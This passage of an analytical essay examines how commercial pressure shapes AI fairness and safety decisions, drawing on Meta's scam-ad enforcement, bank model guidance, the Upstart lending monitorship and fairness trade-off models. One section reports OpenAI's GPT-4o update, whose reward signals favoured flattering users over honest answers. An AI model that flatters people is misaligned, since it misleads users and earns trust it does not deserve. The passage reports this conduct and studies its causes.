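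Suppose 97% of the people the model approves repay their loans, as the supplier promised. This is good evidence for the bank, but a rejected applicant can't use it to judge her own case, because the figure covers only people who got loans. If the model refused her because it read a closed account as an open debt, she needs to see that reason and correct the error. High uptime doesn't help her either, since it measures only how often the model is available.

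The regulator needs evidence about how the bank acts as well as how the model performs. In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, joined two other agencies in replacing their guidance on the models banks use. The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the new guidance covers testing and monitoring, including validation of models from outside suppliers. The OCC expects the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The bulletin says the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it, although a news summary, FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, says the agencies "required" validation of suppliers' models. The agencies also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring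 models.

That guidance excludes generative AI and agents, which can take actions by themselves. In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework mainly for those systems, including their use in credit decisions. (It calls them "super intelligence", the US government's new name for artificial intelligence.) The framework defines assurance as evidence that a bank's controls "continue to operate effectively", and lists testing, documentation and internal audit among the sources of that evidence. An examiner could find all of these in good order at a bank whose model refuses credit to many people who would have repaid. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks.

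Legal compliance is one of the framework's 16 components, so how much an examiner asks about fairness depends partly on what the law requires. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending. From 1977, its implementing regulation referred to an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a practice that unintentionally disadvantaged a protected group. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed those references in 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*, the bureau says the Act does not permit such tests, while a former bureau official hopes the courts will reject the change. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the consumer law organisation NCLC, argues that the bureau is contradicting 50 years of consistent authority.

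Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that lenders can still be liable for such effects under the Fair Housing Act, which covers many mortgages, and under some state laws. It expects the change to have the greatest effect on products such as credit cards, car loans and unsecured personal loans. Our imaginary bank makes personal loans, so it now has less reason under federal law to ask its supplier how the model's refusals compare between groups, though applicants have as much reason as before to want to know.

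An outside auditor could get her part of that answer with a test like the one CarCorp could have run. The bank would lend to a small random sample of the people its model refused, and the auditor would compare repayment between groups. Whether applicants should rely on the result would depend partly on who paid the auditor.

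## Internal records: commercial limits on technical choices

Leaks, lawsuits and companies' accounts of their own mistakes let outsiders compare public promises with what employees wrote and decided in private. These records can also show how a concern dropped out of technical discussions. Employees may never have measured the problem, managers may have overruled employees who had measured it, or the company may have kept the findings to itself.

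### Meta's threshold for banning advertisers

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earns almost all its revenue from advertising. In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on leaked documents about scam advertisements on Meta's platforms. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints that story and the follow-ups, with Meta's replies. The case concerns fraud, not discrimination, but it shows in unusual detail how a company set a decision threshold when its own money was at stake.

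Meta's automated systems estimate the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if that probability was at least 95%. Likely scammers below that threshold could keep advertising but had to pay more to win the auctions that decide which ads appear. Staff called this surcharge a "penalty bid". Staff estimated in late 2024 that users saw 15 billion ads a day with clear signs of fraud, and that these ads brought in about $7 billion a year.

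A threshold implies something about how a company weighs its mistakes. Let p be the probability that an advertiser is a fraudster. Banning the advertiser is worthwhile when

p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a wrongful ban)

At the threshold the two sides are equal, which gives

cost of a wrongful ban ÷ cost of a miss = p ÷ (1 − p) = 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19

A company that bans only at 95% certainty therefore acts as if one wrongful ban were as bad as 19 misses. This ratio is inferred from the threshold, not taken from the documents, and Meta's staff may never have calculated it.

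The invented figures below show what the choice of threshold can do. They assume 10,000 advertisers, of whom 500 are fraudsters.

| Ban at or above | Fraudsters banned | Honest advertisers banned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97 | 3 | 97% | 19% |
| 80% | 272 | 28 | 91% | 54% |
| 50% | 467 | 133 | 78% | 93% |

Lowering the threshold from 95% to 80% catches 175 more fraudsters and wrongly bans 25 more honest advertisers. This is worthwhile if a wrongful ban is as bad as four missed fraudsters, since 25 × 4 = 100 is less than 175, but not if it is as bad as 19, since 25 × 19 = 475.

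There are legitimate reasons for a high ratio. For example, a wrongful ban could put a small shop that finds its customers through Instagram out of business. But the fraudster's payments can also raise the ratio. Suppose that leaving a fraudster alone costs the company $1,000 in complaints and legal risk, while the fraudster pays it $900 for ads. The miss then costs the company only $100. If a wrongful ban costs $1,900, the ratio is 19 and the threshold is 95%. Without the $900, the threshold would be about 66%, and neither figure accounts for the victims' losses.

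The penalty bids complicate the inference, because Meta charged suspicious advertisers more when it did not ban them. If the surcharge alone prevented half the harm, a ban would prevent only the other half, and the extra cost of a wrongful ban would be 9.5 times the full cost of a miss. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the surcharge was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in testing scam reports fell and ad revenue fell slightly. Meta also earned more from each scam ad that still ran, which offset some of the lost sales.

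The documents also show that Meta blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes and stayed open. This gap is less damning than it looks, because big advertisers run more ads and so attract more flags, including mistaken ones. For example, eight flags on 100 ads would be a rate of 8%, while 500 flags on 100,000 ads would be 0.5%. Reuters did not report how many ads these accounts ran.

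### A limit on lost revenue

In a February 2025 document, Meta told the team that vetted questionable advertisers that, for the first half of the year, it could not take actions that would lose the company more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails," and noted that the allowance covered honest ads blocked by mistake as well as scams. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

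If the cap on lost revenue did work as a limit, it is better evidence of commercial influence than the 95% threshold, because a high threshold protects honest advertisers as well as revenue. Once the team reached the cap, it would be unable to act even against a known fraudster.

It is harder to say how tight the limit was. Meta earned about $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that its staff considered a higher legal risk, and $135 million is less than 4% of that. But when Meta removes an ad, another advertiser can take the space, so blocking $100 worth of scams may cost the company much less than $100. Executives also planned to reduce the share of revenue from scams and other banned ads from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025. That would have been very difficult under a strict limit of 0.15% unless other ads replaced most of the lost revenue. The documents therefore don't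 rule out Stone's version.

Meta's conduct in China is clearer. Horwitz and Tham reported in December 2025 that Meta had traced about 19% of its Chinese advertising revenue, more than $3 billion a year, to scams and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then asked the team to pause, after what staff described as a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck" (chief executive Mark Zuckerberg), and later disbanded it. It also shelved other measures that had looked effective in internal tests. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

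That may explain why Meta disbanded the team, but not a later exchange between employees. In May 2025, staff found that 800 accounts had run $28 million worth of rule-breaking ads in a month, mostly under special protections that Meta gave its Chinese partner agencies. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, another said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for only $2.8 million of the ads. Stone said that these numbers were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

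By this point Meta had measured the problem, and its staff had shown that they could halve it. Managers overruled the concern anyway, so a lack of data or training does not explain the retreat.

Meta had also been slow to make scams a priority. In 2022, it rated scam ads a "low severity" problem and told staff to concentrate on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and big brands, because those scams could upset advertisers and public figures. The following year, safety staff estimated that users sent about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports. The staff hoped to reduce that to 75%. Stone said Meta has since greatly expanded its staff working on scam advertising.

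### When inaction became expensive

Meta could learn more about its advertisers by checking their identities instead of relying on a probability. Staff believed that verification would reduce scams and that Meta could introduce it in any country within six weeks. They estimated that verifying advertisers everywhere would cost about $2 billion and reduce revenue by up to 4.8%, which would be $7.9 billion based on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. According to the documents, Meta decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it. Stone replied that verification is "not a silver bullet" and that 70% of revenue already came from advertisers Meta considered verified.

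Taiwan's government threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit there, and Meta verified its advertisers. Since neither the technology nor the scammers had changed, this is the closest the leaked records come to a test of the effect of cost alone. It suggests that the obstacle to verification elsewhere was mainly cost.

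The benefit to users is less certain. Meta found that verification immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29% in the places that required it. Taiwan's government reported that investment scams fell by 96% and impersonation by 94%, but it had also introduced its own scanning system and a reporting portal. And Meta's auction redirected some of the blocked ads to users in other countries, where a staff member noted that "this would go for harm as well."

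Japan never imposed such a rule, and there Meta worked partly on what regulators could see. Officials judged the company by searching its public Ad Library for scams. Staff identified the popular search terms, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. They described the aim as managing "prevalence perception". Stone said this wasn't misleading because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as the library. Each deletion did help somebody, but once staff had cleaned up the searches that officials used, officials could learn little about the rest of the platform from a clean result, just as engineers learn little from testing a model on data it was trained on.

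### Which problems Facebook's responsible AI team took on

In 2018, Facebook (now Meta) set up a small team under Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, a director of AI, to study the social effects of its algorithms. The team later became part of a larger group called Responsible AI. *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021), an investigation for MIT Technology Review, describes how the group came to work on bias and little else.

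The team's early ideas included hiding extreme comments by default to reduce polarisation. The team had few resources until September 2018, three weeks after President Trump accused technology companies of bias against conservatives. Zuckerberg then met Quiñonero, bias became the team's top priority, and it received more money and staff. Until then, Facebook had measured almost none of its thousands of models for bias. Hao argues that Facebook's leaders wanted to prevent regulation that could slow the company's growth. Facebook denied this and said it built the team "because it was the right thing to do".

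If Hao is right, business pressure led Facebook to address fairness but not other harms it had also measured. A company researcher reported in 2016 that 64% of people who joined extremist groups did so because of Facebook's recommendations. A task force formed in 2017 found that reducing polarisation would also reduce engagement, the company's term for how much people click, comment and share. The task force called some of its proposals "antigrowth", and most were not adopted. Hao found that Facebook had not asked any team to change its recommendation systems to limit misinformation. A spokeswoman said the work was spread among teams with the relevant expertise.

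Facebook's responsible AI team built Fairness Flow, a tool that compares a model's accuracy across user groups. Product teams did not have to use it, but they did have to test how a new model affected engagement, and they discarded models that lowered it too much. Pay incentives also depended on engagement and growth.

Even the meaning of fairness was in dispute. The team's guidelines allowed a misinformation detector to flag more posts from one political side if that side posted more misinformation. According to a former researcher, the policy team under Joel Kaplan, a vice president, wanted the detector to affect conservatives no more than liberals.

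| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False posts | 100 | 50 |
| Flagged, with recall of 80% in both groups | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged, if the totals must match | 40 | 40 |
| False posts missed, if the totals must match | 60 | 10 |

Matching the totals makes the ratio of selection rates equal to 1, but it halves recall for group A. The former researcher said Kaplan's team once blocked a medical misinformation detector on these grounds, after the detector had noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. A spokesman for the team denied that newspaper reports of similar interventions showed a pattern, and would not comment on the record about the misinformation models.

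The demand for equal totals has a plausible basis, because the people who labelled the training posts may have judged one side more harshly, which would make the labels as unreliable as arrest records. But the company could have checked for this by having other people relabel a sample of posts. Matching the totals lets false posts through if the labels are accurate, and leaves the bad labels in place if they are biased.

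The evidence for this case is weaker than the Meta documents. Hao relied heavily on interviews, many of them anonymous, and on newspapers' descriptions of internal records. The magazine also corrected a line suggesting that Kaplan himself had used Fairness Flow. Fear of a hostile government is also, at most, an indirect commercial motive.

### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, and the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

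OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

An example with invented scores shows how that can happen. Say the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer wins:

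honest: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72

flattering: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

If the two signals count equally, the honest answer scores 0.60 and the flattering one 0.70, so training now favours flattery. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a thumbs-up is only a proxy for a good answer, and people also give it to answers that merely please them. Trust that results from flattery is unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense.

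OpenAI's standard tests looked good before the launch, and a small group of users liked the new version. The company had no launch test for flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the model because of the users' positive response, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

The company dropped the concern mainly because nobody had measured it. The people who made the decision knew about the testers' unease, but they had figures only for users' approval. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes a short first statement in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

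It is hard to say how much commercial pressure was to blame. Satisfied users are worth money to OpenAI, but the company does not mention revenue, subscriptions or rivals in its account, and a university laboratory that trained a model on the same ratings might have produced the same flattery. OpenAI promised to test for flattery before future launches, and to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials look good. That fix costs far less than verifying every advertiser in the world, which suggests that poor measurement explains more of the problem at OpenAI than at Meta.

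### Findings that stay inside the company

Employees who measure a problem may be unable to disclose it outside the company. In 2020, Google began asking its researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying certain "sensitive topics", according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). These topics included bias in Google's own services. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light.

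One of the papers was about content recommendation systems. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide from the real challenges. The draft mentioned Google's YouTube and raised concerns about "discriminatory or otherwise unfair results". The authors removed all references to Google's products, and the published version says instead that such systems can promote fairness. A keyword count of research papers on fairness would include both versions.

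Another paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. After Google's review, the researchers removed a discussion of the laws this might break, but Google let them publish the finding. Many companies' lawyers would probably have asked for the same cut, so legal caution may explain this case better than a wish to protect sales.

Google declined to comment on the report. Earlier that month, Jeff Dean, a senior vice president, had said that its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year and that the company was improving its review process. Margaret Mitchell, a senior scientist there, warned of "a serious problem of censorship" if Google blocked research for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research.

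Later reports from AI laboratories point to competition as a further motive. In spring 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers. The report drew on accounts from seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The company was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months, according to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Such a delay protects a technical lead and need not conceal any harm. More worryingly, Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays researchers' claims that the company held back results in which its own models performed worse. They said it also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which suggests that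 the company was not concerned only with its own image.

OpenAI has faced similar accusations. Four unnamed people told WIRED in 2025 that the company had grown reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the research team's scope, according to the extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reproduces an internal message that described the company as "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world".

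In *AI Politics 13*, Saunders summarises another journalist's reporting of a more serious allegation. Anonymous sources said that OpenAI's lobbyist had stopped or sidelined several studies, including one on the gap between men's and women's use of ChatGPT. If that is true, the company may never have obtained an answer about fairness, which goes further than withholding one. The journalist interviewed many people by name, including the lobbyist, but this claim has no named source.

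### What leaks leave out

Several governments have sued Meta over scam ads since the Reuters stories, but their complaints provide less independent confirmation than one might expect from their number. The Miami Herald carried a report that Santa Clara County in California, which sued in May 2026, cites the same leaked documents. Rhode Island sued in October, and *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, from the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, also relies on Reuters for central figures. *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026) reports that Meta called that suit "unfounded" and said it had removed more than 159 million scam ads in the past year.

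Figures also change as lawyers repeat them. Reuters reported that Meta had projected $16 billion in revenue from ads for both scams and banned goods. The U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Justice's *DLCA v Meta* (2025) describes the same sum as "profits" from scams alone. Meta says the original estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give Reuters a corrected one.

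Complete documents would settle some of these disputes. The full February 2025 document might show whether 0.15% was an order or a forecast, and later records would show whether the team stopped at that figure. These records could come out if one of the lawsuits reaches discovery, but Meta is trying to end at least one case before then. According to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026), Meta argued in September 2026 that its terms of service do not promise the "impossible task" of shielding users from all misleading content.

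Leaks are also a poor guide to how often companies put revenue ahead of safety. Suppose one company does so in 50 of 1,000 decisions and another in 500 of 1,000. An employee who copies 20 of the worst cases will give a journalist much the same story about either company. The Meta documents are a somewhat better guide because they include managers congratulating staff who had reduced scams, but Reuters chose which passages to quote. Companies' own incident reports have a different bias, since they leave out problems that users never noticed. OpenAI, for example, explained an update that it had already had to publicly withdraw.

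Finally, leaks reveal less about companies that measure and record little. Meta's estimate of its earnings from scams could leak because its staff had made one. CarCorp's files would probably have contained no such figure for the applicants its model might wrongly hold back.

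## Formal models and a lending case: what fairness may cost

A company that never measures how its model treats different groups cannot say what a fairer model would cost. Formal models provide a theoretical estimate. They describe a profit-seeking firm, limit how differently its model may treat two groups, and calculate what the firm gives up. The lender Upstart let an outside monitor make a similar calculation with real borrowers' data.

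### Profit under a limit

A common version of the problem is:

choose the model h that maximises U(h), subject to |SR_A(h) − SR_B(h)| ≤ d

U is the model's value to the firm, which may be profit or accuracy. SR is the selection rate in each group, and d is the largest gap between those rates that the firm will allow. As the firm lowers d, fewer models qualify, so the best value it can get stays the same or falls. The trade-off curve plots the best value for each d. The table shows five invented credit models.

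| Model | Yearly profit | Gap in approval rates | On the curve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | $10.0 million | 20 points | No, Q earns as much with a smaller gap |
| Q | $10.0 million | 14 points | Yes |
| R | $9.8 million | 9 points | Yes |
| S | $9.0 million | 3 points | Yes |
| T | $9.3 million | 16 points | No, Q and R earn more with smaller gaps |

The cost of fairness depends on which model the lender already uses and how much profit the lender is willing to give up. For each lender, the next table shows the model with the smallest gap among those the lender could accept.

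| Model in use | No loss accepted | Loss of up to 2% | Loss of up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Q | R | S |
| Q | Q | R | S |
| T | R | R | S |

A lender using P can narrow its gap by six points without losing profit, and one using T can narrow its gap and earn more. A lender using Q can narrow its gap only by giving up profit. A rule that forbids any loss of profit therefore requires the least change from a firm that has already maximized its profit.

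The formula treats profit as the goal and fairness as a constraint. A firm could instead minimise the gap while earning at least a certain profit. Both versions give the same curve, but in the second the firm has to justify the profit it insists on. American discrimination law is closer to the second version.

### Many models, similar accuracy

P and Q can both exist because of model multiplicity: many models can perform about equally well while making different predictions. A lender that scores 1,000 people with 80% accuracy makes 200 mistakes, and a training program that measures only accuracy rates every set of 200 the same. Changing the sample of past borrowers, or the random numbers that start training, can shift mistakes from one group to the other.

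*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that companies should have to search for equally accurate models with less disparity before using algorithms in employment, housing or credit. If such a model is available, a company can hardly call its own model necessary. The paper also argues that a company defending itself in court should have to show it made a reasonable search.

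Multiplicity also complicates the claim that profit causes unfairness. A firm that cares only about profit has no reason to prefer P to Q. If it ends up with P, probably nobody looked for Q, although the firm may have decided that looking was not worth an engineer's time.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tested a simple search. They trained thousands of models by resampling the data or changing the random numbers, drew as many as 100 at a time, and picked the one with the smallest gap on records they had held back. Then they checked it on further records. On a dataset for predicting which people earned more than $50,000 a year, resampling with random forests, which combine many decision trees, narrowed the gap by about one percentage point compared with the average model drawn, and slightly increased the model's value. With single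 decision trees, it narrowed the gap by 4.5 points and slightly reduced the model's value, but the reduction was not statistically significant. With logistic regression, a simpler method, it narrowed the gap by 1.7 points, with a small but significant reduction in value. On a smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, the search made no significant difference.

So the improvements in fairness that involved no loss of value were modest. The random forests had both the highest value and the widest gaps, so a firm choosing between types of model would still have faced a trade-off. A search aimed directly at reducing the gap might have found larger improvements.

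### When a trade-off remains

Laufer and colleagues also worked out when arithmetic alone forces a firm to choose. In lending terms, they measure a model's value as

U = recall − λ × (1 − specificity)

Here flagging means approving a loan, so recall is the share of good borrowers the model approves, and 1 − specificity is the share of bad borrowers it approves. The number λ sets how much approving bad borrowers matters. If group A repays more often than group B, some rule with equal approval rates can match the firm's current model as long as that model's value is no higher than

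U* = 1 − min(n_A ÷ n_good, λ × n_B ÷ n_bad) × (repayment rate in A − repayment rate in B)

where each n counts the applicants of that kind.

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, and 80 in group A and 60 in group B would repay. Suppose also that a default costs the lender five times what a good loan earns. Then λ = (5 × 60) ÷ 140 = 2.14, and U* = 1 − (100 ÷ 140) × 0.20 = 0.86. A perfect model would approve 80 people from group A and 60 from group B, a gap of 20 percentage points. The cheapest way to remove the gap is to refuse 20 good borrowers from group A, which leaves 120 of the 140 good loans, or 0.86 of them, the same as U*.

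A more ordinary model, which approves 85% of good borrowers and 20% of bad ones, has a value of only 0.85 − 2.14 × 0.20 = 0.42. A lender using it cannot argue that equal approval rates are mathematically incompatible with its profits. But a model with a value of 0.95 would produce a gap in approval rates of at least 13 points.

This result is weaker than it may look, because the rule with equal approval rates requires knowing who will repay, and no lender knows that. A lender whose model has only the facts on an application form may face a trade-off much sooner. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that their result shows that better rules exist, not that firms can easily find them. The example also shows a problem with the measure, since a lender can close the gap by refusing 20 good borrowers from group A, without lending to anyone else in group B.

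Laufer and colleagues show that, with complete information about the population, a fast method can get very close to the smallest possible gap. A firm might still object that the search is too hard, because even with that information, deciding whether any rule matches the current model with a smaller gap is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. This difficulty would not matter much if the law ignored tiny improvements.

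Plaintiffs have the opposite problem, because it is too easy to find a model that looks better in hindsight. For example, a rule could approve only the people in the lender's old records who repaid, plus everyone who applied later. It would be perfectly accurate on the old records and show no gap between groups on the new ones, but it would be useless for deciding on the next applicant. Laufer and colleagues therefore propose that courts ask how an alternative could reasonably have been expected to perform on new applicants.

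An honest search for a fairer model can also look bad in hindsight. When Laufer and colleagues picked the best of 100 resampled random forests, that model had the smallest gap on new records only 37% of the time in the income data and about 1% of the time in the German data. So a firm that searches in good faith will often reject a model that later proves fairer, and punishing it for that would give firms another reason not to search.

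### What the search leaves out

All these results take the target variable and the training data as given. Laufer and colleagues say they set both aside for clarity, and that a plaintiff could challenge either. This is a large omission, because CarCorp could have compared thousands of models for predicting a credit score above 500 without finding one that matched applicants with willing dealers.

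Each target has its own trade-off curve, so a firm can be at the best point on one curve while a different target would give it more profit and a smaller gap. A model that corrected for biased labels would look less accurate on the company's records, so part of the apparent loss of accuracy from fairness would come from errors in the data.

### What the law asks a business to give up

US law calls unintentional but avoidable discrimination "disparate impact". The test has three steps:

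1. Does the model disproportionately harm a protected group?
2. Does it serve a legitimate business need? This is the defence of business necessity.
3. Could a less discriminatory alternative also serve that need?

In court, the plaintiff has to establish the first and third points, and the firm has to establish the second. The third point turns the trade-off into a legal question, because "serve that need" could mean serving it equally well or just well enough.

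Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) shows that official tests for a less harmful alternative are worded differently. In a 1989 employment case, the Supreme Court referred to "equally effective" alternatives. The federal housing department declined to use that phrase in its 2013 rule, under which the test is only whether another practice could serve the firm's interests. Under the official commentary on lending law, the test was whether the need could "reasonably be achieved as well" in a less harmful way. One court decided that "equally effective" meant comparable rather than identical.

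Suppose a lender uses model Q and a plaintiff proposes model R, which earns 2% less and narrows the gap from 14 points to 9. On the strictest reading, the lender may keep Q. Under the housing department's wording, it would probably have to switch. Relman Colfax, the law firm that monitored Upstart, knew of no directly comparable case that settled how much performance a lender must give up. A court has to decide whether the lender should bear the loss, which engineers can estimate.

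### Upstart and its alternatives

Upstart runs an online platform that uses machine learning to approve and price consumer loans, which banks and investors fund. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center reported that lenders such as Upstart might disadvantage people who had attended historically Black colleges by using education data. Upstart disputed the findings. That December, it agreed with the centre and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let Relman Colfax test its model. The agreement limited the search for alternative models to those that would maintain the model's "predictiveness" (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020).

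Before the tests, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores to grouping them by their graduates' income. It also adjusted the figures so that colleges where one racial group made up at least 80% of students would, on average, count the same as others.

The monitor found that Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of white applicants' rate. It treated any ratio below 90% as a reason to look for alternatives, a stricter standard than the four-fifths rule of thumb. It found no good evidence that any single variable was a stand-in for race or sex, so removing one variable would not have solved the problem.

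The monitor then tried many combinations of variables and training settings. Most of the resulting models predicted too poorly or did not improve the ratio enough. The monitor concentrated on two, which the table compares with Upstart's model.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
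| Partners' expected profit | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |
| Partners' expected annual return | 0.45 percentage points lower | 1.27 percentage points lower |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Better | Better still, at least 0.90 |

Both alternatives would have raised approval rates for Black applicants. The public version of the report shows the drawbacks of each model but omits the approval rates and the size of the improvement, along with other figures that Upstart considered sensitive.

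The banks and investors would have borne most of the cost. Upstart earns a fee on each accepted loan, so its direct income would have risen under either model. But disappointed investors might later have taken their money elsewhere.

The monitor may also have overstated the lost profit, because it assumed that the predictions of Upstart's own model were correct. Suppose that model gives an applicant a 20% chance of default and the alternative gives her 15%. If the alternative offers her a cheaper loan, the discount counts as a loss even if 15% is the right figure. The calculation also leaves out good borrowers whom Upstart had refused, since nobody knows how they would have repaid.

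Model 2 was about as good as Upstart's model at identifying people who would default. Upstart's error measure also covers early repayment, which can reduce investors' income but doesn't mean the borrower is in trouble. This suggests that much of Model 2's extra error came from predicting early repayment. If a court accepted only the prediction of defaults as a legitimate need, Model 2 might have involved no relevant loss of accuracy. The monitor assumed, without testing it, that Upstart's broader target was legitimate, so here too the choice of target affects how much accuracy is considered lost when a model is made fairer.

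The case for Model 4 was weaker. It would have been right more often when it labelled someone a likely defaulter, but it would have missed more of the people who did default. (One sentence in the report reverses this, but the conclusion is correct.) Lending to those people would have harmed them too, so the additional loans would not all have benefited borrowers.

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was finished. Nobody deployed either alternative, so their effects remain estimates.

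### Why the monitor and Upstart disagreed

Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations. But Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), explains that Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how to decide whether an alternative model performed well enough. An invented example shows how their approaches differed. Both models make predictions for the same five portions of the lender's records, and a lower error is better.

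| Portion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 970 | 990 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 1,030 | 1,000 |
| Alternative | 975 | 994 | 1,005 | 1,015 | 1,036 | 1,005 |

Upstart compares the two models on each of the five portions and would reject the alternative because it is worse on all of them. The monitor estimates how much the current model's average might vary by chance. The standard error here is 10, which gives a range of 990 to 1,010. The alternative's average falls within that range, so the monitor would accept the alternative.

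Upstart's method is better at showing whether one model predicts worse than another, because a difficult group of borrowers raises both models' errors and the effect cancels out. But a difference can be certain and still too small to matter. The monitor meant its range to deal with this, but it does so imperfectly, because the range shrinks as the firm runs more tests while a one-point error costs investors the same amount. In Upstart's case, the range was 10 points with five portions and about five points with 15, although the monitor thought the narrower range was probably too strict.

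A firm's conduct when fairness is not at issue is a better guide to how much performance it can give up. Relman Colfax argues that a lender which tolerates a 5% decline in performance before rebuilding a model cannot easily call the same decline unacceptable in a fairer one. Upstart typically updates its model only if the error falls by at least one point, so it could hardly object to an alternative that was half a point worse. It has stronger grounds to object to Model 2, which was almost five points worse.

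The monitor had some evidence that such differences shrink once a model is in use. In a simplified experiment, an alternative model was 8.9 points worse than the baseline on loans from the training period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. It did better than the baseline on two of the five portions of the later loans. However, the monitor had used some later data to decide which variables to remove, so the test was not fully independent.

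Upstart replied that its business depends on making the most accurate predictions possible, because its investors are sensitive to errors in assessing risk. The monitor warned that under such a strict standard, firms would "rarely if ever" adopt fairer models. A firm has usually tuned its current model to do well on the same measure it uses to judge alternatives, so the alternatives start at a disadvantage.

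This may be why the monitor found trade-offs common in practice, while research on multiplicity suggests that fairness can often be improved without losing accuracy. Laufer and colleagues mostly used standard settings, but Upstart had a strong incentive to tune its model for accuracy. Upstart was probably closer to Q in the first table than to P.

Upstart also cited operating costs as its reason for limiting its search. It agreed to look for alternatives whenever the approval ratio fell below 0.90, but planned to use its newer search method to reduce disparities only when the ratio fell below 0.80. According to a joint announcement on Upstart's website, the company offered its own alternative, which it said could substantially reduce disparities, but the monitor did not validate the claim.

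The Upstart case is unusually direct evidence of commercial influence. The company knew about the disparity, had seen an alternative, and rejected the proposed standard partly because of what its investors wanted. Missing data and lack of training explain little of that decision. But Upstart had volunteered for the scrutiny, so the case is weak evidence about lenders that would never have agreed to it.

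### Enforcement in late 2026

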